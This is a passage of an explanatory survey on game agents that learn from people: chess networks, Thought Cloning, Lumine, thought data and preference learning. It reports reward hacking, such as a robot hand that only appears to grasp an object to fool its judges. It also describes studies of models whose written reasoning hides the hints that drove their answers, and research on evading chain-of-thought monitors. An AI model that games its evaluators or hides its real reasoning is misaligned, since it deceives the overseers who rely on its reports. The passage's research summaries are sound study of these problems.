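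They also found one route by which the information reaches the first move. Attention heads pass information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often passes it from the follow-up move's square to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified where the follow-up move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

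Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in such puzzles. But the researchers chose puzzles likely to require looking ahead, and they examined only the best line of play, whereas a search compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer and branching lines. He found signs of look-ahead to the player's third move and weak signs for the fourth. He also tested 609 positions with two moves that Leela liked about equally. Disturbing the activity at the follow-up square of one line often made Leela more likely to begin the other, as a program comparing the two lines would. Cruz accepts that he cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. His probes also found information about the opponent's replies, but when a reply landed on a square that no other move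 in the line used, patching that square had no significant direct effect. Leela may not use that information, or it may use it in a way that patching doesn't detect.

A network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests, which showed the usual signs of look-ahead. In 87% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. When they adjusted Leela's internal activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them.

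This failure may look human, since a person can also calculate a winning sacrifice and then play safe. But it makes copying human thinking harder, because researchers who find a reasoning process in a network still have to check that it determines the move.

### Leela learned from search, not from people

None of this planning came from human games. Leela trained on games it played against itself, and Jenner and colleagues explain that this network learned to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier version. Each search examined many positions, and the network had to match its conclusion in a single pass, so training strongly favored some form of look-ahead. The result shows that planning can arise inside a network without anyone programming it, but not that a network can pick up human planning from human moves.

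People choose moves partly by calculating, so a network trained on their games might learn to look ahead too. Nobody seems to have published results from running Jenner and colleagues' tests on Maia or any other network trained on human games. The closest work is two studies of Maia-3, the most accurate of the human-move predictors described earlier.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. He did this with the rating input set to 19 values from 700 to 2500, and calculated the average depth of the computation:

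average depth = ∑ (layer × effect) / ∑ effect

For instance, if one head in layer 2 and one in layer 6 each change the score by 1, the average depth, weighted by effect, is 4. If the layer 6 head's effect grows to 3, the average rises to 5. From the lowest to the highest ratings, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, and by about half a layer for forks by other pieces.

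Litman compares this with the finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The similarity is probably superficial, because a later layer in the network doesn't correspond to a move further ahead in the game. The depth also increased for quiet moves and for blunders, which don't require long calculation. And if depth in the network reflected how far it looked ahead, checkmates in three moves should have shifted more than checkmates in one. Relative to other moves in the same positions, checkmates in three shifted by 0.12 layers and checkmates in one by 0.15, a difference within the margin of error.

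Monroe and colleagues looked for recognisable concepts in an earlier version of Maia-3. They trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce what two middle layers compute, using 8,192 features, few of which are active at once. They looked at the positions and squares that activated a feature most strongly and described what these had in common. One feature responds to an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop. Others respond to a square from which the player's knight could give check, or to an enemy king in danger of checkmate on its back row. In a sample of 20 features from each layer, most had a clear description, but the researchers could not interpret several.

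These features resemble the familiar patterns that psychologists think chess experts recognise. That is encouraging, but the descriptions come from inspecting examples by hand, and the researchers did not report changing any features to see whether Maia-3 would then choose another move. The features also concern the current position or the next move, so they are not evidence of longer plans. Monroe and colleagues describe a related finding, an attention head that follows many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king movement late on, but they illustrate it with Leela-CF, a different network that learned from engine games.

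### What the network infers about the player

Knowing how strong a player is helps predict their next move. Karvonen never gave his chess language model any ratings, but a probe on its activity could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on a network with random weights reached 69.3%.

To test whether the network uses this estimate, he averaged its activity separately over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones. He then used the difference between the two averages as a direction to add to the activity or subtract from it. Subtracting it reduced the network's score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%, while adding it raised the score slightly, to 72.3%.

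The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves. The network normally scored 16.7% in these games, but adding the skill direction raised this to 43.2%. The network probably scored so low without it because random moves resemble bad play, so it predicted that more bad play would follow. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as the work of weak players. The network could play considerably better than it did, but its training rewarded predicting what weak players would do.

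*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigated how Maia-2, which takes the players' ratings as input, imitates weaker players. The researchers collected over a million positions in which its top choice changed from a blunder to the best move as the rating increased. They then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating, so Maia-2's activity contained almost the same information about these concepts when it blundered as when it played well.

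The researchers next retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's activity into moves. Maia-2 then chose the best move in 82.8% of positions at ratings below 1200, up from 14.4%. They conclude that the network has as much chess knowledge at lower ratings but uses it differently.

If they are right, Maia-2 probably makes some human mistakes through a different process than people do. A beginner who leaves a knight undefended has often failed to notice the threat, and in van Opheusden and colleagues' model of human play, players also sometimes overlook patterns. Maia-2's internal activity represents the threat, but the network plays the bad move anyway.

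However, the retraining experiment exaggerates how much Maia-2 could do with the information it already has. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each concept, using only positions in which that concept mattered. This selection provides a hint, much like telling a player that there is a fork in the position. The retrained layers lost much of their advantage when the researchers tested them on other concepts. A less drastic intervention had a smaller effect but still supports their conclusion. Strengthening internal features related to the relevant concept raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features.

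### A student that plays like none of its teachers

A network trained on many people may also combine them into a player who never existed. Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess networks on games by players up to a certain rating. The network that learned only from players rated up to 1000 could play well above that level, but only at a low *temperature*. Temperature is a setting, T, that controls how strongly the agent favours its most probable moves:

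p_T(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the agent chooses moves with the probabilities that the network predicts. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always plays the top one. Suppose half of all players find the best move in some position and the others make one of two mistakes:

| Move | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| First mistake | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
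| Second mistake | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the players in the training data. The same averaging lets Maia outplay the people it learned from. It can work even with a single player whose mistakes are random. But if most players make the same mistake, the model repeats it.

An example with three players shows why the result doesn't play like any individual. Ann, Ben and Cara each play the same three positions. Ann goes wrong only in the first, Ben only in the second and Cara only in the third. Two of the three find the right move in every position, so an agent that follows the majority makes no mistakes. It plays better than any of them, but agrees with each of them in only two of the three positions.

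An agent that follows the majority also mixes up different players' plans over a whole game. It might begin an attack because most players would, then make a defensive move because most players would in the new position, even if hardly anyone would do both.

Raising the temperature to 1 restores the mistakes but doesn't make the network play like one particular person. If the network has no information about who is playing, each move may reflect a different player's habits. Earlier moves can reduce this problem when they reveal something about the player, such as the player's rating in Karvonen's network, but knowing a player's rating is still far from knowing that person's reasons for a move.

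## Can an agent be trained on players' thoughts as well as their actions?

A player's moves don't reveal most of the reasons behind them, so some developers have tried to include those reasons in the training data. *Thought data* is text that explains a player's actions and is matched to them in time. A player may say it aloud during the game, an annotator may write it afterwards, or a program may generate it. An agent trained on it learns to write a short statement, such as a plan to collect wood before dark, and then act.

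Text recording players' thoughts could distinguish players who make the same move. The three chess players in the first section all captured the same pawn, but one might have said "free pawn", another might have recited three moves, and the third might have mentioned his coach. Training on these words copies the players' thinking only if the words describe that thinking and the agent's own words influence what it does. An agent can play well even if neither condition is met.

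### Thought Cloning

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, proposed an agent made of two networks, which run one after the other at every step:

1. The thought generator receives the mission (an instruction in words), everything the agent has observed so far and its earlier thoughts. It writes a new thought.
2. The action generator receives the mission, the observations and the new thought. It chooses an action.

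Each demonstration contains a thought as well as an action for every step, and training adds the losses for the two:

L = −∑ₜ [ α log π(thₜ | m, o₁, …, oₜ, th₁, …, thₜ₋₁) + log π(aₜ | m, o₁, …, oₜ, thₜ) ]

Here m is the mission, thₜ is the demonstrator's thought at step t, and α sets how much the thoughts count compared with the actions. Hu and Clune set α to 2. Suppose the demonstrator's thought has five words, and the thought generator gives each of them a probability of 0.8. The loss for the thought is then −5 log 0.8 = 1.12, which α doubles to 2.23. If the action generator gives the right action a probability of 0.9, that adds 0.11, for a total of 2.34.

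This formula doesn't require the action to follow from the thought. Training favours an action generator that uses the thought only where it helps to predict the action. If a room has a red door and a blue door, and the demonstrator is equally likely to open either, the best prediction without the thought gives each door a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. With a thought that names the red door, the loss can fall almost to zero. But if the room has only one door, the observation is enough to predict the action, and a network that ignores the thought does just as well.

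### A program's thoughts, not a person's

Hu and Clune tested the method in BabyAI, a simple game in which an agent explores nine connected rooms, shown from above. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 grid of squares in front of it and can't see through walls or closed doors. A mission might be to pick up a red ball and then put a blue key next to a green box. Finding these objects can take hundreds of steps, and some doors open only with a key of the same colour.

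Despite the paper's subtitle, *Learning to Think while Acting by Imitating Human Thinking*, the thoughts in its experiment came from a program rather than from people. BabyAI comes with a solver, a program that follows hand-written rules and keeps a list of what it still has to do. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate the solver's internal states into sentences. If the solver was about to open a red door to see what was behind it, the sentence was "open red door to explore". They produced a million demonstrations this way. To add noise, they inserted a random thought and up to six random actions with a 1% chance at each step.

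This made the solver a much better source of thoughts than any person. The reasons it output came straight from the states that controlled its actions, it output them at every step, and it always used the same phrases. The experiment therefore tests what an agent can gain from nearly perfect thought data, not whether people can provide such data.

Hu and Clune compared the Thought Cloning agent with two others. One was a plain behavioural clone, with nearly the same network as the action generator. The other had almost exactly the same design as the Thought Cloning agent, including both networks, but was trained only on actions. Its thought generator passed numbers instead of words to the action generator, so it could develop useful internal steps of its own. Hu and Clune trained each agent five times and tested it on 512 new mazes.

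The Thought Cloning agent learned much faster than the plain clone and was still ahead at the end of training. It also beat the agent of equal size, so its advantage did not come just from having more parameters. Both comparisons at the end of training gave p = 0.008, the lowest value the statistical test can produce with five runs per agent. This means that every Thought Cloning run beat every run of the other two agents.

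Neither comparison shows that thinking in language caused the improvement. The solver's sentences gave the agent its current subgoal, which the other two agents had to infer from the actions. Labeling each kind of subgoal with a number might have helped just as much.

### Harder mazes

Hu and Clune then tested the agents on missions that were longer or more complex than was typical in training. They measured length by the number of steps the solver needed, which averaged 84 in training. They scored complexity by giving one point for each object to reach or pick up, one for each door to open, two for each object to put next to another, and one for each requirement about order. The mission with the ball and the key scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, while the training average was 2.7.

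The Thought Cloning agent did better than the plain clone at every level of difficulty. When both trained further on the harder mazes, the Thought Cloning agent also adapted better at every level but one, where both were already close to perfect.

The hardest mazes were rare in the training distribution, though Hu and Clune describe them as outside it. A mission of the highest complexity had a probability of less than 0.00016 of appearing in training, and one of more than 425 steps had a probability of less than 0.000057. A million demonstrations could therefore include up to about 160 of the first and 57 of the second. The results are good evidence that the thoughts helped the agent with unusual combinations of familiar tasks, but weaker evidence about how it would handle new kinds of situations.

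In another test, the researchers replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's. The agent then completed nearly all of the mazes, even the hardest. It could therefore control its movement well enough, and most of its failures came from writing the wrong thoughts.

### Practising with wrong thoughts

During training, the action generator can receive either the demonstrator's thought or the one the thought generator just produced. Using the demonstrator's thought, a common technique called teacher forcing, makes early training easier because the thought generator's output is nonsense at first.

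In an early version, Hu and Clune used teacher forcing throughout. The agent did well in training but often failed in tests, where it went back and forth between wrong plans without trying anything new. It had trained only on correct thoughts, so it had never practised recovering from a wrong one. This is another case of compounding error, in which the agent's own sentences lead it into situations the demonstrations do not cover.

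Hu and Clune next tried switching from the demonstrator's thoughts to the agent's own all at once, but the agent then produced too many nonsensical thoughts. They then reduced the share of the demonstrator's thoughts gradually, from 100% at the start of training to 0% at the end, and this worked. They found the fault by reading the agent's thoughts, which is a practical advantage of the method. Watching a plain clone walk back and forth would have given them much less information about what was wrong.

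### Stopping the agent when it states an unsafe plan

Readable thoughts also make it possible to stop an agent before it acts. Hu and Clune added a check that halted the agent whenever its thought mentioned a forbidden action. They tested three rules, which forbade touching anything red, picking up any ball, and picking up the mission's target object. The check prevented almost all forbidden actions without further training.

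It worked because the agent nearly always announced its next action. Hu and Clune measured how often it named an action other than ordinary movement before taking it, and the score was close to perfect even in the hardest mazes. But the agent had learned from a program that always names its next step in one of a few fixed phrases. A person playing might say "right, let's grab that" without mentioning the object's colour, and a check for the word "red" would miss it. Hu and Clune warn that the method is not a complete safety solution, and that agents trained on people's thoughts could learn to give false but persuasive reasons.

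### Lumine

*Lumine* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research group, describes an agent that trained on thoughts written by people. It plays *Genshin Impact*, a role-playing game in which players explore a large three-dimensional world, fight, solve puzzles and talk to characters. The developers started with a vision-language model of 7 billion parameters and trained it in three stages:

| Stage | Data | Purpose |
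|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,731 hours of human play | Basic control of the game |
| 2 | 200 hours of play with instructions | Connecting language to actions |
| 3 | 15 hours of play with written reasoning | Writing a thought when one is needed |

For the last stage, annotators watched 15 hours of recordings of other people playing and wrote about 15,000 first-person thoughts as though they were the player, an average of one every 3.6 seconds. These recordings are less than 1% of the data, so Lumine learned most of what it knows about playing from actions alone. In the first stage, it learned to interact with objects, then to fight and use menus, and finally to find its way around, without any text explaining how.

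Lumine receives five frames per second and predicts the keyboard and mouse inputs for the next fifth of a second, divided into six short intervals. It can write a thought before each prediction, but usually doesn't. The developers chose not to have it write one at every step because doing so takes time and, in fast continuous control, tends to produce hallucinations (text that doesn't match what is on the screen).

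The thoughts also act as Lumine's memory. It keeps at most the last 20 steps, which cover four seconds, but its thoughts stay available for longer. If a character asks for three flowers, the conversation soon drops out of the recent steps. Lumine can still act on the request a minute later if it recorded it in a thought.

### What the written thoughts added

After the second stage, Lumine succeeded at more than 80% of tasks lasting from ten seconds to a few minutes. After the third, it completed the first act of the game's main story, which takes about an hour, as efficiently as expert players. It then finished the next two acts, which take people about four hours. The written reasoning did not cover these acts, although the recordings in the first stage did.

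These results suggest that the reasoning stage helped Lumine connect short tasks into long ones. But comparing the two success rates can't measure the gain, because one test involved following an instruction for a minute and the other involved completing a story over hours. Lumine's starting model had also already been trained on a great deal of text, so the annotated recordings may have taught it mainly when to write a thought and what to mention, while the reasoning came from the earlier training. Other developers have prompted general language models to complete an hour of the main story in *Red Dead Redemption 2*, another open-world game, without training them on any player's thoughts.

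Lumine also transferred to places and games it had not trained on. It travelled to a new region of *Genshin Impact* and completed a one-hour mission there. Without further training, it completed 100 minutes of missions in *Wuthering Waves* and the first chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*, which takes about five hours. It transferred much better than most of the agents described earlier. But all three are role-playing games in which characters give the player missions, and they usually show the current objective on the screen. An agent can get far by reading that objective and going where it points.

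An agent that uses its thoughts as memory can be misled by its own false statements. If Lumine lit two torches and then wrote that it had lit all three, four seconds later it would no longer have the frames that contradict this, but it would still have the false statement. To correct the mistake, it would have to look at the torches again and trust what it saw over what it had written. The annotators' thoughts were presumably mostly right, so training on them would give the agent little practice at this, as in the early version of Thought Cloning.

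### Lumine 2

*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes the agent's successor, which its developers announced in December 2026. The new agent trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. It can use the last 24 seconds of its play in detail, along with a record of the past several minutes. It finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a long action game set in a future city, in 23.7 hours, and that of *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23. People take an average of 27.3 hours to play *Cyberpunk 2077*, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), but many of them stop to look around, so the difference is weak evidence of relative skill.

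Lumine 2 also completed the story of *Phantom Liberty*, an expansion of *Cyberpunk 2077* that was not in its training data. The expansion has a new plot and a new district, but it keeps the main game's controls and most of its rules. Starting with a new account in *Genshin Impact*, the agent took 14.3 hours to complete the story that the first Lumine completed in about five. New players have to gain levels before they can start some of the later missions, which may account for much of the difference.

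According to Zou, control of the keyboard and mouse is no longer the main obstacle. The recurring failures involve memory and in-context learning, or learning something new during play without further training. Written thoughts could help with both, since an agent can note that a certain enemy resists fire and use the note in the next fight. But the agent first has to recognise that the fact is worth noting. The completed games reflect the whole system, so they do not show how much its thoughts contributed.

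### Sources of thought data

Researchers have obtained thoughts in several ways, which differ in who produces the text and when:

| Source | When the text appears | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player speaks while playing | During the action | Game-TARS | Speech is slower than play |
| Another person annotates a recording | Afterwards | *Lumine* | The annotator has to guess the reasons |
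| Player narrates an online video | During or after the action | Proposed by Hu and Clune | Much of the talk is for the audience |
| One player instructs another | Before the action | Data from strategy games | Orders often leave out the reasons |
| Language model writes the text | Afterwards | Part of the data for *SIMA 2* | The model has no access to the player's mind |
| Fixed rules translate a program's states | During the action | Hu and Clune | The demonstrator is not a person |

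Game-TARS, which ByteDance researchers introduced in October 2025, is the main example of an agent that learned from speech. Its developers recorded players thinking aloud as they played, so the words came from the person making the decisions. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) lists about 22,000 hours of training data for Game-TARS, though only some of it included thoughts. Like Lumine, Game-TARS writes a thought only at some steps. It performed well in Minecraft, browser games and shooters, often better than general vision-language models of similar size. To reduce causal confusion, its developers also changed how the training weighted repeated actions, so the thoughts are only one possible reason for its success.

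Timing remains a problem even when players say their thoughts aloud as they play. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a ten-word thought takes four seconds. At five steps per second, that is 20 steps, and the player may have changed her mind before finishing the sentence. If the training program attaches the thought to the moment she stops speaking, the agent learns to state reasons for things it has already done. The delay matters less in a turn-based game, where nothing happens until the player moves.

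Online videos offer far more data. Hu and Clune point out that there are already millions of hours of videos of people talking while they do things, many of them recordings of games. They suggest using an inverse dynamics model to infer the key presses from the video and matching these with the transcript. A language model could remove many irrelevant remarks, such as requests to subscribe. Remarks that are relevant but misleading would be harder to remove. For example, a presenter may explain a choice in a way that makes her look skilful, or describe a lucky escape as a plan.

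When one player gives orders to another, the words come before the actions and help to cause them. Hu and Clune cite a dataset of such orders from a strategy game that two people played together. A player may order more archers without mentioning the enemy aircraft that prompted the order.

In November 2021, before any of these agents existed, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which would pay people for thought data. MIRI wanted transcripts of text adventures, in which a player types what a character does and a narrator describes what happens next. The writers would also record the narrator's thoughts behind each passage. MIRI hoped a language model trained on these transcripts would state its reasoning in a form that people could read and perhaps correct.

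MIRI offered $200,000 for the first ten transcripts, each about 1,000 steps long, or about $20 per step. It offered a further $1 million for a team that could produce them on a larger scale. The project has had little visible influence on later work on game agents, and no well-known agent appears to have trained on its transcripts. Soon after the announcement, researchers found that prompting alone could get language models to write out intermediate steps, which made written reasoning much cheaper to obtain. The transcripts were also meant to record a narrator's thoughts about a story, so even a complete dataset would have contained little about how players choose their actions.

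### Can players report what they are thinking?

Every human source of thought data assumes that people can say why they act as they do. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made the best-known case for this in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that people can report whatever has their attention if they say it as it occurs to them. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head might say "six fours are 24, carry two", while someone else might say "24 times 30 is 720". Their answers are the same, but their words show that they are using different methods, which are prone to different mistakes.

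Ericsson and Simon distinguished thinking aloud from explaining. A person who only voices her thoughts may slow down but should otherwise think much as she would in silence. Giving reasons for each step takes additional thinking, which can change what she does next. A review by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) supports the distinction. It combined 94 comparisons with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance. But people asked to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked silently.

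A player who explains each decision to an audience may play differently than she would alone. Her explanations could match the recorded play quite well and still misrepresent how she normally plays.

The evidence against trusting such reports comes mainly from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position when asked for a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

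Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold both at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord and set it swinging, and many then found the solution within a minute. Most of them didn't mention the hint when he asked how they had found the solution.

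In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks proposed another possible explanation for the stockings experiment. People may have examined the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair unless an earlier one seemed better. If so, they would have been right to deny preferring a position, though the researchers were interested in a different question.

The two sides disagree less than their reputations suggest. Ericsson and Simon's claim covers thoughts people attend to and say aloud at the time. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people afterwards about influences they may never have noticed, and Ericsson and Simon would also expect those answers to be unreliable. Both accounts fit the chess player, who can recite the three moves she calculated but can't say why the capture came to mind first.

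By this standard, thought data should be most reliable for slow decisions, such as those in chess or strategy games, and least reliable for aiming and dodging. Even in chess, it would miss any part of an expert's skill that determines which moves she thinks of.

Nisbett and Wilson also described their experiments to people who had not taken part, and these observers gave much the same reasons for the participants' behavior as the participants had. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common beliefs about why people do things. This bears directly on Lumine, because an annotator who writes a player's thoughts from a recording is in the same position as the observers. Her account may be no worse than the one the player would have given an hour later, partly because the player would also be guessing.

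### Does the agent's thought drive its action?

Suppose that an agent's thoughts match a player's perfectly. They might still have no effect on what it does. Researchers can test this by changing the thought while leaving everything the agent sees the same, then comparing

π(a | o, th) and π(a | o, th′)

where th′ is the altered thought. For example, an agent at a fork writes that it will go left to reach a chest, and gives turning left a probability of 0.9. If the probability drops to 0.2 when a researcher changes "left" to "right", the thought has a large influence on the action. If it drops only to 0.88, the agent has chosen its direction in some other way, and the sentence merely accompanies the choice.

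The Thought Cloning agent responds to its thoughts. When Hu and Clune supplied the solver's thoughts, the agent completed mazes in which it had otherwise failed. The halting experiment is weaker evidence of this, because a thought can predict an action without causing it. The solver's thoughts were sensible in the situations where the agent received them, so it would be more revealing to supply a bad thought, such as a plan to open a door that the agent has just found to be useless, and see whether the agent acts on it.

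Research on language models gives reason for caution. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer. Much like Nisbett and Wilson, the researchers introduced an influence and checked whether the explanations mentioned it.

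*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers added a hint to each question. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned it 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may be out of date, but the experiment shows that training a model to write more reasoning does not by itself make the reasoning complete.

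In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then let the model answer. The answers changed often on some sets of questions but hardly changed on others, so the model had not needed the reasoning there. On most tasks, larger models relied on the reasoning less, probably because they could find the answer without writing anything down.

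This suggests that written thoughts matter most when the task is too hard to do without them. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* by making a hidden task difficult enough that the models had to work through it in writing. The models then had difficulty keeping the task out of their reasoning. A hint that gives away an answer requires no such work, so a model can use the hint without mentioning it.

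A game agent needs written thoughts more at some moments than at others. When an enemy swings a sword at Lumine, everything it needs is on the screen, and it could dodge equally well whatever it had written, so a thought about the fight may be little more than commentary. But when it has to remember which of three characters asked for the flowers, and the conversation is no longer among its recent steps, its earlier thought may be the only record of the answer. Its action then almost has to depend on that thought if it is to do better than guess.

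An experiment could check this by editing one of Lumine's stored thoughts to say that the agent has already delivered the flowers. If Lumine then sets off for the next mission, its written record controls its actions. A person who read the same false entry in her own notes might also move on, but she might instead remember that she never found the third flower.

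## What have games let agents learn about people, and how safely?

An agent can also learn about people by asking what they prefer, working beside them or bargaining with them. Researchers often study this in games because mistakes there do little harm and the agent can start again immediately. They can also repeat the same episode with a hundred people and log every move and message. Willing participants are easy to find because people enjoy games.

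Many games keep a score. Researchers can hide the score from an agent, let people teach it what to do, and then use the score to check what it learned.

### Comparing clips of Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with seven Atari games. Their method suits tasks where people can recognise good play but can't demonstrate it. Three processes run at the same time:

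1. The agent plays, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to increase a predicted reward.
2. A person sees two clips of this play, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better or that they are equally good.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher rewards to the clips that people prefer.

If r̂ is the reward that the predictor gives to each step, the chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

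P(clip 1) = exp(∑ r̂₁) / ( exp(∑ r̂₁) + exp(∑ r̂₂) )

If the rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 73%. The predictor's loss increases by 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and by 1.31 if they choose the second. This calculation applies the same Boltzmann model of imperfect choice to clips. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

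The comparisons don't fully determine the reward. Adding 5 to the reward for every step wouldn't change the predictions, because both clips in a comparison have the same number of steps. The researchers therefore shift the rewards so that they average zero. They also train three predictors and ask people about the clips the three disagree on most.

For each Atari game, contractors read a short description and then made 5,500 comparisons, which took about five hours. At the American minimum wage, their work would cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing. The agents learned to play most of the games, though often less well than agents that could see the score. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than a similar one that trained on the score. An untrained agent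 rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns points, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

People could also teach behaviour that the score does not reward. After about 1,300 comparisons, an agent learned to drive alongside the other cars in Enduro instead of passing them.

The agents sometimes exploited mistakes in the learned reward. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward predictor learned only part of what mattered. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up extremely long, repetitive rallies. The agent had reached situations that nobody had compared, a problem known as distribution shift. Collecting comparisons throughout training largely prevented such failures.

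Another failure is harder to fix because it fools the people judging the clips. In a blog post about the work, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Further comparisons, which would have corrected the Pong agent's reward, would have reinforced this mistake. The researchers had to add visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

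*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* uses no demonstrations in its Atari experiments. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), combined preferences with demonstrations, and its agents beat plain imitation in seven of nine games.

### Minecraft tasks that have no score

The MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 asked teams to build Minecraft agents for four tasks: finding a cave, making and photographing a waterfall, building an animal pen, and building a house in the style of a village. The game does not measure success at these tasks, which can depend on whether a waterfall is beautiful or a house fits its village. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) contrasts BASALT with an earlier Minecraft contest, in which the reward was known and teams could use only a fixed set of demonstrations. BASALT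 allowed any feedback that a contractor who knew Minecraft could give after less than 30 minutes of extra instruction.

Judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. According to the *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the three winning teams used very different approaches, performed about equally well overall and did best on different tasks. One of them, KAIROS, wrote out the steps of each task by hand and used trained networks mainly to recognise the surroundings and move around. Much of its agent's understanding of the tasks therefore came directly from programmers.

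The 2022 contest focused on adapting large existing models, including the one from OpenAI's Video PreTraining. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes how teams trained these models further with human feedback. Judges also watched recordings of people doing the tasks and rated the people well above every program. That gap may have narrowed since, because later agents are much more capable in Minecraft.

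Ratings from comparisons show who did better but not whether anyone succeeded. If one agent builds half a pen and another builds nothing, the first wins. *BEDD* (2023) allows closer study by providing nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks, along with more than 3,000 detailed comparisons by judges.

### Cooking with a partner

In a competitive game, an agent can do well while knowing little about people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this is not true in cooperative games. In their competitive example, the agent picks the option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and a mistake by its opponent raises its score to 7. In the cooperative example, it picks the option worth 8 points with a perfect partner, and a mistake by the partner leaves them both with 1 point.

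They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks have 400 steps to serve as many soups as they can. For each soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. The researchers designed five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks easily get in each other's way. For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They used half of the recordings to clone a human player, then trained an agent by reinforcement learning to work with the clone.

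Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the clone scored higher than the two agents that had trained only with programs like themselves. The difference was clear overall, but it came from three of the kitchens. In the other two, where the clone was a poor model of human play, the clone-trained agent did about as well as the better of the other agents.

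The agents' mistakes show what they had failed to learn. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. It would wait for its human partner to bring soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in the same direction and kept bumping into people who went the other way, until the people gave in. The clone-trained agent could either lead or follow.

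The clone was crude. It sometimes walked into its partner repeatedly, so the researchers made it take a random action whenever it had been stuck for three steps. It also never adapted to its partner, although real people quickly learned to work around an inflexible agent. Carroll and colleagues therefore considered whether their results came simply from a clumsy, unpredictable partner exposing the agent to more situations, regardless of whether the clone resembled a person, but they thought this unlikely.

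### A good partner that learned without human data

Two years later, a study at DeepMind gave that explanation more support. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which works in two stages:

1. They train 32 agents by self-play, each from different random starting weights, and save each agent before training, when it has reached half its final score, and at the end.
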